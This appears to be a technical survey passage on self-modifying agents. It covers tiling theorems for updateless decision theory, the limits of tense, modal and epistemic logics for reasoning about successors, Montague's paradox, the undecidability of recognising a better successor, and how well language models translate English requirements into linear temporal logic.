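UDT 1.0 considers one press at a time. Let r be the probability it assigns to pressing red in the other round, and suppose it does not treat its present choice as evidence about that round. Pressing red is then worth $5r and pressing green $10(1 − r), so it presses red if r is above 2/3. If r is 0.8 in both rounds, red is worth $4 and green $2, so the agent presses red twice and gets $5. If nobody told it which round it was in, both presses would be responses to the same observation. It would then compare $10 for green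 with $5 for red and press green.

### Three tiling theorems

In the framework of Demski and colleagues, every self-modifying act has a counterpart that looks the same but modifies nothing. If a robot can rewire itself with a soldering iron, it can also pretend to do so, and no observer could tell the difference. So for any policy that includes rewiring, there is another that replaces the rewiring with the pretence and then makes all the choices the rewiring would have forced. This second policy produces the same outward behaviour without any self-modification.

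The first theorem assumes *policy fairness*, which means the value of a policy depends only on its outward behaviour. In a fair world, an agent may lose utility for walking east but not for running on a certain kind of processor. Given policy fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy, because a policy that behaves the same way outwardly without self-modifying is also available and is worth exactly as much.

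This result is nearly trivial, because the proof uses nothing about how later versions make decisions and would work equally well for an agent that always chose the worst policy. A UDT 1.1 agent settles every later act in one calculation, so it has no independent later decision to trust. Demski and colleagues also consider it unrealistic to build a powerful agent that chooses its whole policy in this way.

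The second theorem concerns UDT 1.0. An agent using it would sometimes choose to modify itself. Suppose the agent can also rewire itself, in the first round of the button experiment, to press green in the second round. Pressing green and rewiring is worth 10, while pressing red is worth 4, so the agent presses green and rewires itself.

To exclude such cases, the theorem assumes *policy coordination*. Under this assumption, if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each of its acts, judged separately, is at least as good as the agent's actual act at that point. The button experiment violates this assumption because pressing green twice is the better policy, but a single press of green seems worse than a press of red.

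Given policy fairness and policy coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying act. The twin of its actual policy is as good as the policy itself, so by policy coordination the twin's harmless act is at least as good as the self-modifying one. Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this result either. The agent's trust in itself follows from the assumption that its separate judgements fit together, which is close to assuming that its decisions are good.

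The third theorem replaces these assumptions with five others. Here "argmax" means the option with the highest value.

- *Limited self-modification*: each self-modifying act fixes exactly one other choice, and it cannot force further modifications.
- *Fine-grained fairness*: a self-modifying act is worth the same as its lookalike would be if the later version were going to make the forced choice anyway.
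- *Faith in joint argmax*: take the best pair of an act now and an act later. A0 expects at least as much from "A1 does its part of the best pair, whatever that is" as from the best pair spelled out.
- *Action coordination*: A0 is certain that the act A1 finds best on its own is also A1's part of the best pair.
- *Knowledge of the decision procedure*: A0 is certain that A1 will do whatever UDT 1.0 selects.

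Suppose A0 can only wait or rewire itself, and A1 will then play one of two chess moves, x or y. A0 expects a utility of 6 if it waits and A1 plays x, and 7 if it waits and A1 plays y. The proof that A0 has no reason to force either move runs as follows:

1. By fine-grained fairness, forcing y is worth the same as waiting when A1 would play y anyway, which is 7. Forcing x is worth 6.
2. No forced move can therefore be worth more than the best pair, "wait, then y", which is worth 7.
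3. By faith in joint argmax, waiting is worth at least 7, given that A1 plays its part of the best pair, whatever that is.
4. By action coordination, A1's part of the best pair is the move that A1 finds best on its own.
5. By knowledge of the decision procedure, A1 will play that move. Waiting is therefore worth at least 7, so A0 does not prefer to rewire itself.

### Knowing the value but not the act

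The third theorem partly satisfies the Vingean principle, because A0 has to know how A1 decides but not whether A1 will play x or y. Good's theorem satisfies it less fully, since in the stock example A0 can work out what A1 would do in each state, even though it does not know which state A1 will observe.

Faith in joint argmax nevertheless requires A0 to know a great deal. A0 may not know the result of comparing x with y, just as a person can write down two long sums without knowing which total is larger. If A0 values x at 6 and y at 7 but thinks A1 is equally likely to choose either, it expects only 6.5 from leaving the choice to A1, so it would rather force y.

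To avoid this, A0 must expect at least 7 from A1's move before it knows what the move will be, so its estimate must be as high as if it already knew the move. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

The reasoning behind Good's theorem suggests when such an estimate would be justified. Suppose A0 treats A1's selection as evidence about which move is good:

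| If A1 selects | Chance | Value of x | Value of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1/2 | 8 | 6 |
| y | 1/2 | 4 | 8 |

x is still worth 6 on average and y 7, but A0 now expects 8 from leaving the choice to A1. This defence requires a theory of how the result of a calculation can count as evidence, and A1 must use that evidence. In UDT 1.0, A1 judges by the same original probabilities as A0.

Demski and colleagues hope to base such a theory on logical inductors, whose probabilities improve as they calculate. However, a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost arbitrary, so it is a bad idea for the agent to do whatever it would have committed to at the start. They also note that the third theorem needs an agent that can form expectations about its own expectations, and this self-reference requires special care. They expect that one could relax the limit on self-modification, though perhaps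 not remove it. An agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change was good, because it never sees all the consequences.

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an undated, unsigned online manuscript with no sign of peer review, tries to weaken the assumption of faith in joint argmax. It allows A0's estimate to fall short of the value of the best pair by up to ε and concludes that A0 prefers a self-modifying act by at most ε. One can check this result against the five steps above, since only step 3 uses the assumption, and steps 4 and 5 leave the shortfall unchanged. In the chess example, the shortfall is 7 − 6.5 = 0.5, which is the amount by which A0 prefers forcing y to waiting.

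The manuscript treats action coordination and knowledge of the decision procedure similarly. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, a small chance that either assumption fails adds only a small amount to the bound. For example, a 1% chance that action coordination fails adds at most 0.02, because the proof counts the chance once under each of two suppositions. This also follows from elementary probability, so it does not depend on the manuscript's standing. Errors of all three kinds therefore add rather than multiply. But for a single decision, the bound is useful only if A0 has some reason to think the errors are small.

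The manuscript also claims that the errors shrink as the agent learns, so that its average preference for modifying itself tends to zero over many rounds. The argument for this claim is much longer, and the claim deserves less confidence until others have checked it. One version of the argument requires that the agent's act at one point be no evidence about its act at another. A second version instead has the agent commit to trying every pair of acts infinitely often, but in a share of rounds that tends to zero. The agent could try the lookalikes to avoid carrying out irreversible modifications.

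Even if the claim is correct, an average is a weak guarantee against self-modification. A strong preference for rewiring in one round out of a million hardly affects the average, but acting on it once may be irreversible. The argument also assumes that predecessor and successor form their expectations in the same way. The manuscript leaves open what happens when the successor has its own way of forming them, as it would if A0 had designed a new agent.

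## What translation into a formal language loses

An agent can apply the results about trust and tiling only to claims it can write in a formal language. Many claims about versions translate without loss. Others, such as those involving "now", first-person belief or comparisons across times, need more than modal or tense logic provides. But a richer language may make the agent's theory inconsistent, or leave the agent without an algorithm for checking what it has written.

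### Tense operators as quantifiers

Every formula of basic tense logic has an equivalent in first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "all" and "some". The *standard translation* turns each basic sentence q into a predicate Q(x), "q is true at time x", and each tense operator into a quantifier over times:

- Fq becomes ∃y(x < y ∧ Q(y)).
- Gq becomes ∀y(x < y → Q(y)).

For P and H, we write y < x instead. "And", "or" and "not" stay as they are.

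Take GFq, "the work will always still lie ahead". We translate G first, which gives "for every y later than x, Fq is true at y". Then we translate Fq, evaluated at y:

∀y(x < y → ∃z(y < z ∧ Q(z)))

Like GFq, this formula is false at day 0 on the earlier four-day timeline because no day after day 2 satisfies Q(z).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the inner quantifier could reuse x instead of introducing z, so two variables are enough to translate any tense formula into first-order logic. An algorithm can decide whether a first-order formula with two variables is valid, so validity in basic tense logic is also decidable.

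Tense logic can even express a condition on timelines that no first-order sentence about "earlier than" can express. On a timeline where "earlier than" is transitive, the formula H(Hq → q) → Hq is true at all times, whatever q means, if and only if no line of predecessors goes back forever. The formula is Löb's, with H in place of the box.

Prior nevertheless thought that translation into first-order logic loses something. His example was "Thank goodness, that's over!" The speaker is relieved that something is over now, not that it ended on a particular date. Jane's thought that her meeting starts *now* depends on the present in the same way.

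The operators F, G, P and H also cannot express "the agent will keep working until someone replaces it". Hans Kamp therefore added "until" and "since" in 1968:

- A U B is true at t if and only if B is true at some later time s, and A is true at every time between t and s.
- A S B is true at t if and only if B is true at some earlier time s, and A is true at every time between s and t.

If ⊤ is a sentence that is always true, ⊤ U B means the same as FB. If ⊥ is a sentence that is always false and time comes in steps, ⊥ U B means the same as XB, because ⊥ would have to be true at any time between now and when B is true, so there can be no time in between.

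Kamp proved that on a single timeline without gaps, U (until) and S (since) can express every temporal operator that first-order logic can define. This covers most of what an agent wants to say about a line of versions. But U and S cannot express "Every second version checks its own code, whatever the others do", because first-order logic cannot define it from "earlier than" alone.

The theorem also requires time to form a line. Versions that copy themselves and merge form a partial order, and Dov Gabbay showed that no finite number of operators is enough for all partial orders, because a finite set can't count arbitrarily many successors. Each operator's definition uses a fixed number of variables, which nested operators can reuse, but a first-order formula needs another variable for each further successor it counts, unless the successors differ in some way or are ordered.

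### Two successors exactly alike

Basic modal logic cannot express that a version has at least two immediate successors. Two models show this, in which the worlds are versions and the worlds accessible from a version are its immediate successors. In the first model, A0 has one successor, B1. The second differs only in that A0 has another successor, C1, and the same atomic sentences are true at C1 as at B1. Neither B1 nor C1 has successors, so the same modal formulas are true at A0 in both models.

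The standard way to show that modal logic cannot tell two models apart is to find a *bisimulation*. This is a relation that links worlds of one model to worlds of the other. Whenever it links w to w′, three conditions must hold:

1. The same basic sentences are true at w and w′.
2. For every v accessible from w, some v′ accessible from w′ is linked to v.
3. For every v′ accessible from w′, some v accessible from w is linked to v′.

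Linked worlds agree on every modal sentence. They agree on basic sentences by condition 1. Combining sentences they agree on with "and", "or" or "not" cannot create a difference. Suppose all linked worlds agree on A, w is linked to w′, and ◇A is true at w. Then A is true at some v accessible from w. By condition 2, some v′ accessible from w′ is linked to v, so A is true at v′ and ◇A is true at w′. Condition 3 gives the same result in the other direction.

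In the example, we link A0 in the first model to A0 in the second, and the first model's single B1 to both B1 and C1 in the second. All three conditions hold, so no modal sentence is true of A0 in one model and false in the other. Neither "I will have two successors" nor an instruction to make at most one copy can therefore be translated. Adding P and H does not help, because each successor has one predecessor and the relation links those predecessors too. The sentence ◇p ∧ ◇¬p requires two successors, but only because p must be true at one and false at the other.

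First-order logic expresses the claim easily:

∃y∃z(y ≠ z ∧ Succ(x, y) ∧ Succ(x, z))

Johan van Benthem proved that a first-order formula about one world has a modal equivalent if and only if it never distinguishes two worlds linked by a bisimulation. Translation into modal logic therefore loses exactly those first-order properties that can distinguish such worlds.

Duplicates also explain why plain tense logic cannot rule out a time that recurs. *Logic 2* takes a world that is accessible from itself, adds an exact duplicate, and makes each accessible from the other instead of from itself. Every sentence keeps its truth value at the original world. So any formula that holds on every timeline without loops also holds on timelines with loops.

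One repair is to add operators that count, such as "in at least two accessible worlds". The resulting *graded* modal logic still has an algorithm for validity. Hybrid logic can also count successors by naming them. If i and j are names, ◇i ∧ ◇j ∧ @ᵢ¬j means that A0 has two distinct successors, named i and j.

### A successor that reasons better

A0 may expect A1 to prove theorems that A0 cannot. In a *normal* modal logic, this expectation is always false. Such a logic contains axiom K and lets us put a box in front of any theorem, so every version already knows all logical truths. A1 can still know more than A0 about which world is actual.

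In standard epistemic logic, the box covers everything that follows from what an agent knows, whether or not the agent has derived it. This is the problem of *logical omniscience*. *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (Bolander, 2003) treats the theorems of an agent's theory as its implicit knowledge and the axioms as its explicit knowledge. When the agent proves a theorem, it adds the theorem to its axioms. A later version of the agent, A1, may therefore have many more axioms than the current version, A0, although their theories have exactly the same theorems. Because the box covers implicit knowledge, translating with it loses the only difference between A0 and A1, which is in their axioms.

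Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern's logic of *awareness* adds a list of sentences for each agent at each world. An agent explicitly knows a sentence A if □A is true and A is on its list. If a difficult theorem is on A1's list but not on A0's, A1 explicitly knows it and A0 does not.

The drawback is that the lists can be arbitrary. One might contain "A and B" but not "B and A", and the logic does not explain how A1's list became longer. If a list contains whatever the agent has thought of, A0 knows every mathematical answer it has thought of that follows from its axioms. If a list contains only what the agent has worked out, the model assumes the difference in reasoning it was meant to describe.

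Another repair limits the length of proofs. Suppose A0 knows only what it can prove in 100 steps, while A1 can use 1,000. A1 then knows a theorem whose shortest proof has 400 steps, and A0 does not. But axiom K fails under this repair. If A0 can prove A → B in 80 steps and A in 60, combining the proofs takes 141 steps, so A0 may know both premises without knowing B. This is realistic, but we must now track proof lengths in every inference about what A1 knows, and those lengths also depend on the proof system.

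Bolander mentions *impossible worlds* as a third repair. A0 does not know a theorem if it thinks a world where that theorem is false is possible. But the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not" may fail at such a world, so the model has to specify directly which sentences are true there.

### Belief as a predicate

Bolander treats knowledge and belief as predicates that apply to names of sentences. Let B₁("A") mean that A1 believes A, and K₁("A") that A1 knows A. Since a variable can replace the name, an agent can generalise about beliefs:

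- ∀x(B₁(x) → True(x)): everything my successor believes is true.
- ∃x(B₁(x) ∧ ¬True(x)): my successor has a false belief.
- ∀x(K₀(x) → K₁(x)): my successor knows everything I know.

A box must be followed by a sentence, so □₁x is not a formula if x stands for a name. We can adopt □₁A → A as an axiom for each sentence A separately, but the agent still has no single sentence covering every case that it could deny or suppose. For example, it could not reason, "If my successor knows everything I know, I can delete my notes."

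Bolander gives an example in which a program, Ole, has sent two others, Bill and Sue, to gather information about cool jazz from the internet. Ole finds that Bill has visited every site Sue visited, and infers that Bill knows everything Sue knows about the subject. Ole can then question Bill alone and give Sue another task. An agent with notes from two predecessors could save time in the same way.

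The predicate also avoids logical omniscience, because B₁ can apply to one sentence and not to a logically equivalent one. But an agent needs some rules for drawing conclusions from what it knows. If we add axioms stating that it knows all theorems of logic and everything that follows from its knowledge, it is logically omniscient again.

Predicates of sentences carry a more serious risk, because they can make a theory inconsistent. By the diagonal lemma, a language that can name its own sentences and express basic arithmetic contains sentences that refer to themselves. Alfred Tarski used the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", to show that no consistent theory of this kind can have a predicate for which True("A") ↔ A holds for *every* sentence A of its own language. So the first two generalisations above cannot have their full intended meaning in the agent's own language.

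Richard Montague proved a similar result for knowledge in 1963. In Bolander's version, a theory that includes a weak arithmetic is inconsistent if it contains these four principles:

1. Whatever the agent knows is true.
2. The agent knows each instance of principle 1.
3. The agent knows the theorems of the weak arithmetic.
4. If the agent knows A → B and knows A, it knows B.

Let β be a sentence that arithmetic proves equivalent to "the agent does not know β". The contradiction takes three steps:

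- Suppose the agent knows β. By principle 1, β is true, so the agent does not know β. The supposition contradicts itself, so the agent does not know β.
- The agent can reach the same conclusion. The argument used only "if the agent knows β, then β" and "if β, then the agent does not know β". The agent knows the first by principle 2 and the second by principle 3. By principles 3 and 4, it knows that it does not know β.
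- By principle 3, the agent also knows that if it does not know β, then β is true. By principle 4, it knows β, which contradicts the first step.

If A0 has adopted these principles about A1, A0's theory is the inconsistent one. The corresponding principles for a box are consistent in ordinary modal logic because it has no sentence like β. Bolander notes that logics with boxes have the same paradoxes once they can encode sentences and substitute one expression into another.

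The problem remains if we replace knowledge with belief. In 1980 Richmond Thomason dropped principle 1 and restated the other three as principles about belief. He also assumed that the agent never believes both a sentence and its negation, and that whenever it believes a sentence, it believes that it does. The last two steps of the argument still work, so the agent believes β and believes that it does not believe β. But by the last assumption it also believes that it does believe β, so it has contradictory beliefs.

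Bolander proves another version without principle 2, so the agent does not have to believe that its own beliefs are true. This version instead assumes that whenever the agent does not believe something, it believes that it does not believe it.

Bolander shows that self-reference can arise by accident, even if nobody gives the agent a sentence as odd as β. A robot that moves blocks hears of a striped block and correctly notes, "I know nothing about a striped block." But if the robot knows this, it does know something about a striped block. With principle 1 and an obvious definition of "about", the robot's theory is inconsistent. A narrower definition of "about" avoids this case, but the designer has to notice the problem first.

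### Ways round Montague's theorem

Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque proved that both Montague's and Thomason's principles are consistent if we restrict them to *regular* sentences. In a regular sentence, the knowledge predicate applies only to names of particular regular sentences, never to a variable. The agent can still write "my successor knows everything I know", but the principles no longer cover this sentence or the other generalisations that made the predicate attractive.

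Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus extended the result to a larger class of sentences, and Bolander strengthened it using graphs. He draws an arrow from each sentence to the sentences it refers to, to its parts, and to its instances. A sentence is self-referential if a path of arrows leads back to it. The graphs show which sentences to keep out of the principles, or where a weaker logic would make them harmless. This seems the most promising approach for an agent that needs to generalise about its successors, since it excludes sentences because they are circular and not just because they contain a variable.

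A second approach divides the language into levels. A predicate at one level applies only to sentences from lower levels, so no sentence can refer to itself. "Everything my successor believes is true" then covers only beliefs below a certain level, so it does not cover a successor that reasons at the same level as its predecessor. The sequence of weaker and weaker theories has the same drawback.

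The agent could also use a weaker logic. In a *many-valued* logic, β may be neither true nor false. In a *paraconsistent* logic, a contradiction does not imply every other sentence. But the agent then has to give up some ordinary steps of proof, even when it reasons about unproblematic subjects.

We can also keep the box and quantify over propositions instead of sentences. The formula ∀p(□₁p → p) means that everything A1 believes is true, and it leads to no paradox if propositions are sets of worlds. But logical omniscience remains, because logically equivalent sentences express the same set of worlds. Most logics with such quantifiers also have no algorithm for deciding validity.

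### Recognising a better successor

The rule "Replace me if and only if the new version is better" can be clear in a formal language and still be impossible to carry out. Brian Moser and colleagues prove this in *The Self-Improvement Problem* for a simple standard, under which a program scores 1 if it halts with output 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. A *gate* is a program that takes the current version p and a candidate q, always halts, and accepts or rejects q. They show that no gate accepts exactly the candidates that score higher than p.

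Suppose there were such a gate, and let p be a program that outputs 0. Let q be a candidate that runs the gate on p and q, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts q and 1 if the gate rejects it. Such a program exists by Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program use its own code. The gate is wrong either way, because q is no better than p if the gate accepts it and better than p if the gate rejects it.

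The result is close to Rice's theorem that no algorithm can decide any nontrivial question about what programs compute. For a fixed p, whether q is better than p is such a question. Moser and colleagues acknowledge this, but their proof also constructs the candidate that defeats a given gate. They then consider an easier task, in which a search program only has to find one better candidate on a list whenever the list contains one. Even a search program that can read the code that generates the list fails, because the list can contain a candidate that does the opposite of what the search program predicts.

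Randomness does not help either. If a gate always halts and errs with probability at most 1/3, a deterministic program can try all the gate's possible coin tosses and take the more likely answer, which would give a perfect gate. Hiding the gate's code may stop someone from finding the candidate that defeats it, but that candidate still exists.

A gate that accepts only candidates with a proof of improvement never wrongly approves a candidate if the proof system is sound, but it misses infinitely many real improvements. A program can list every pair of versions for which such a proof exists, but no program can list every pair in which the second version is better. To do so, it would have to confirm that the first version never outputs 1, even if that version runs forever.

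Testing with a time limit restores the guarantee for a weaker standard. If a candidate scores 1 only when it outputs 1 within T steps, and there are finitely many candidates, the agent can run each for T steps and choose one that improves the score. The troublesome candidate no longer causes a problem, because it would have to run the whole test itself, which takes more than T steps.

But an agent that replaces itself repeatedly can improve on every test and still get worse. In an example by Moser and colleagues, each new version solves one more task quickly, gives up on one task entirely, and solves the rest too slowly for the test to count them. With ten tasks:

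| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Not solved | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| A2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| A3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| A4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| A5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

No version tries to deceive the gate. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, so they recommend such tests.

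A related question is when a successor can do without its teacher. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives an example in which a learner has to find out which of a number's last three binary digits count towards its label. The learner knows that the label is 1 if an odd number of the digits that count are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the true rule counts the last two digits. For the numbers 3, 5 and 6, the teacher gives the labels 0, 1 and 1. These labels also fit a rule that counts only the third digit from the right, but the two rules disagree about the number 1. Asking about 6 didn't help, because the first two labels already determined the third. If the learner asks about 1, 2 and 4 instead, it can identify the rule and no longer needs the teacher.

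The learner can do this because it knows what kinds of rule are possible and which questions distinguish them. Lu proves that no general procedure can work out a sufficient set of questions from the code of the possible rules, even if there are only two. This is because the two programs might compute the same function, and no algorithm can always tell whether they do. As with the gate, the problem can be solved if somebody supplies the missing information.

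### The cost of reasoning about knowledge and time

Even when an algorithm exists, it may be too slow to use. In the 1980s Joseph Halpern and Moshe Vardi determined how hard it is to decide whether a formula about knowledge and time is valid. They compared 96 logics, which differ in features such as whether there is one agent or several, whether agents forget or learn, and whether the language has an operator for common knowledge.

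For linear time, their results show how expensive perfect recall is:

| Assumptions | Difficulty of deciding validity |
|---|---|
| No link between earlier and later knowledge, no common knowledge | polynomial memory, as for linear temporal logic alone |
| Perfect recall, one agent | doubly exponential time |
| Perfect recall, several agents | decidable, but no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the time |
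| Perfect recall, several agents, common knowledge | no algorithm |

In the third case, the height of the tower grows with the number of times a formula switches between agents, as in "A knows that B knows that A knows". In the last case, no computable list of axioms yields all the valid formulas either. Two copies of a program that never forget anything can therefore state claims about their common knowledge, but they have no general method for determining which are valid.

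These are worst cases, and a planner often has an easier problem. If it has a finite model of its situation, it can check whether a formula is true in that model instead of whether it is valid in all models. It can also avoid long chains of "A knows that B knows". Still, the results give an agent a reason to assume perfect recall only where its plan depends on it.

### From English to a formula

A formula may also fail to mean what its author intended. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) reports three written surveys and a round of interviews, spread over two years, on how researchers and learners understand linear temporal logic (LTL). Participants translated between English and LTL in both directions, and judged whether formulas were true of particular sequences of events. They made the most errors when translating from English into LTL.

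Language models make similar mistakes. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models released in 2025 each translate 15 requirements from real software documents five times, in separate sessions. They judged all 450 formulas by hand and accepted any with the right meaning, even if it differed from their own translation. The share of correct formulas ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2.

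Most of the requirements caused little trouble, but the models translated one correctly only 17% of the time. It allows an operator to override an automatic setting except under two conditions, e and h. GPT 5-mini translated it as:

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → Xp)

Here a means that somebody has selected the automatic setting, and p means that the override is permitted. The formula requires permission when neither e nor h holds. When either holds, the "if" part is false, so the formula is true even if the override is permitted, which means it leaves out the prohibition. An agent that translated "my successor may rewrite itself except during a handover" in this way would not restrict rewriting during a handover.

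The models also scored just 27% on a requirement that the person who started a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. Many formulas covered the speaker or the listeners but not both. Newcomb and Ochoa conclude that requirements about permissions, exceptions and roles are harder than long requirements with an explicit order of events. LTL itself may contribute to this because it describes a single history and has no operator for "may", so the translator has to hide the permission inside a basic sentence such as p.

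The sample is small, and newer models may do better. The scores also depend heavily on the task. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tests translation in a given context. Its own system's formulas were grammatically correct 93.7% of the time, but equivalent in meaning to the correct formulas only 27.8% of the time. The best general-purpose language model in that comparison, the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 15.4% equivalence after seeing five examples.

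English, Walker and Simon (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, identify a gap in earlier tests that may explain part of the difference. Systems had scored nearly perfectly, but the tests measured only whether a system found the right logical structure, not whether it could connect the basic sentences to the objects and events of a new situation. A0 can write G¬open correctly and still fail to protect the cellar if A1 connects "open" to the wrong valve.
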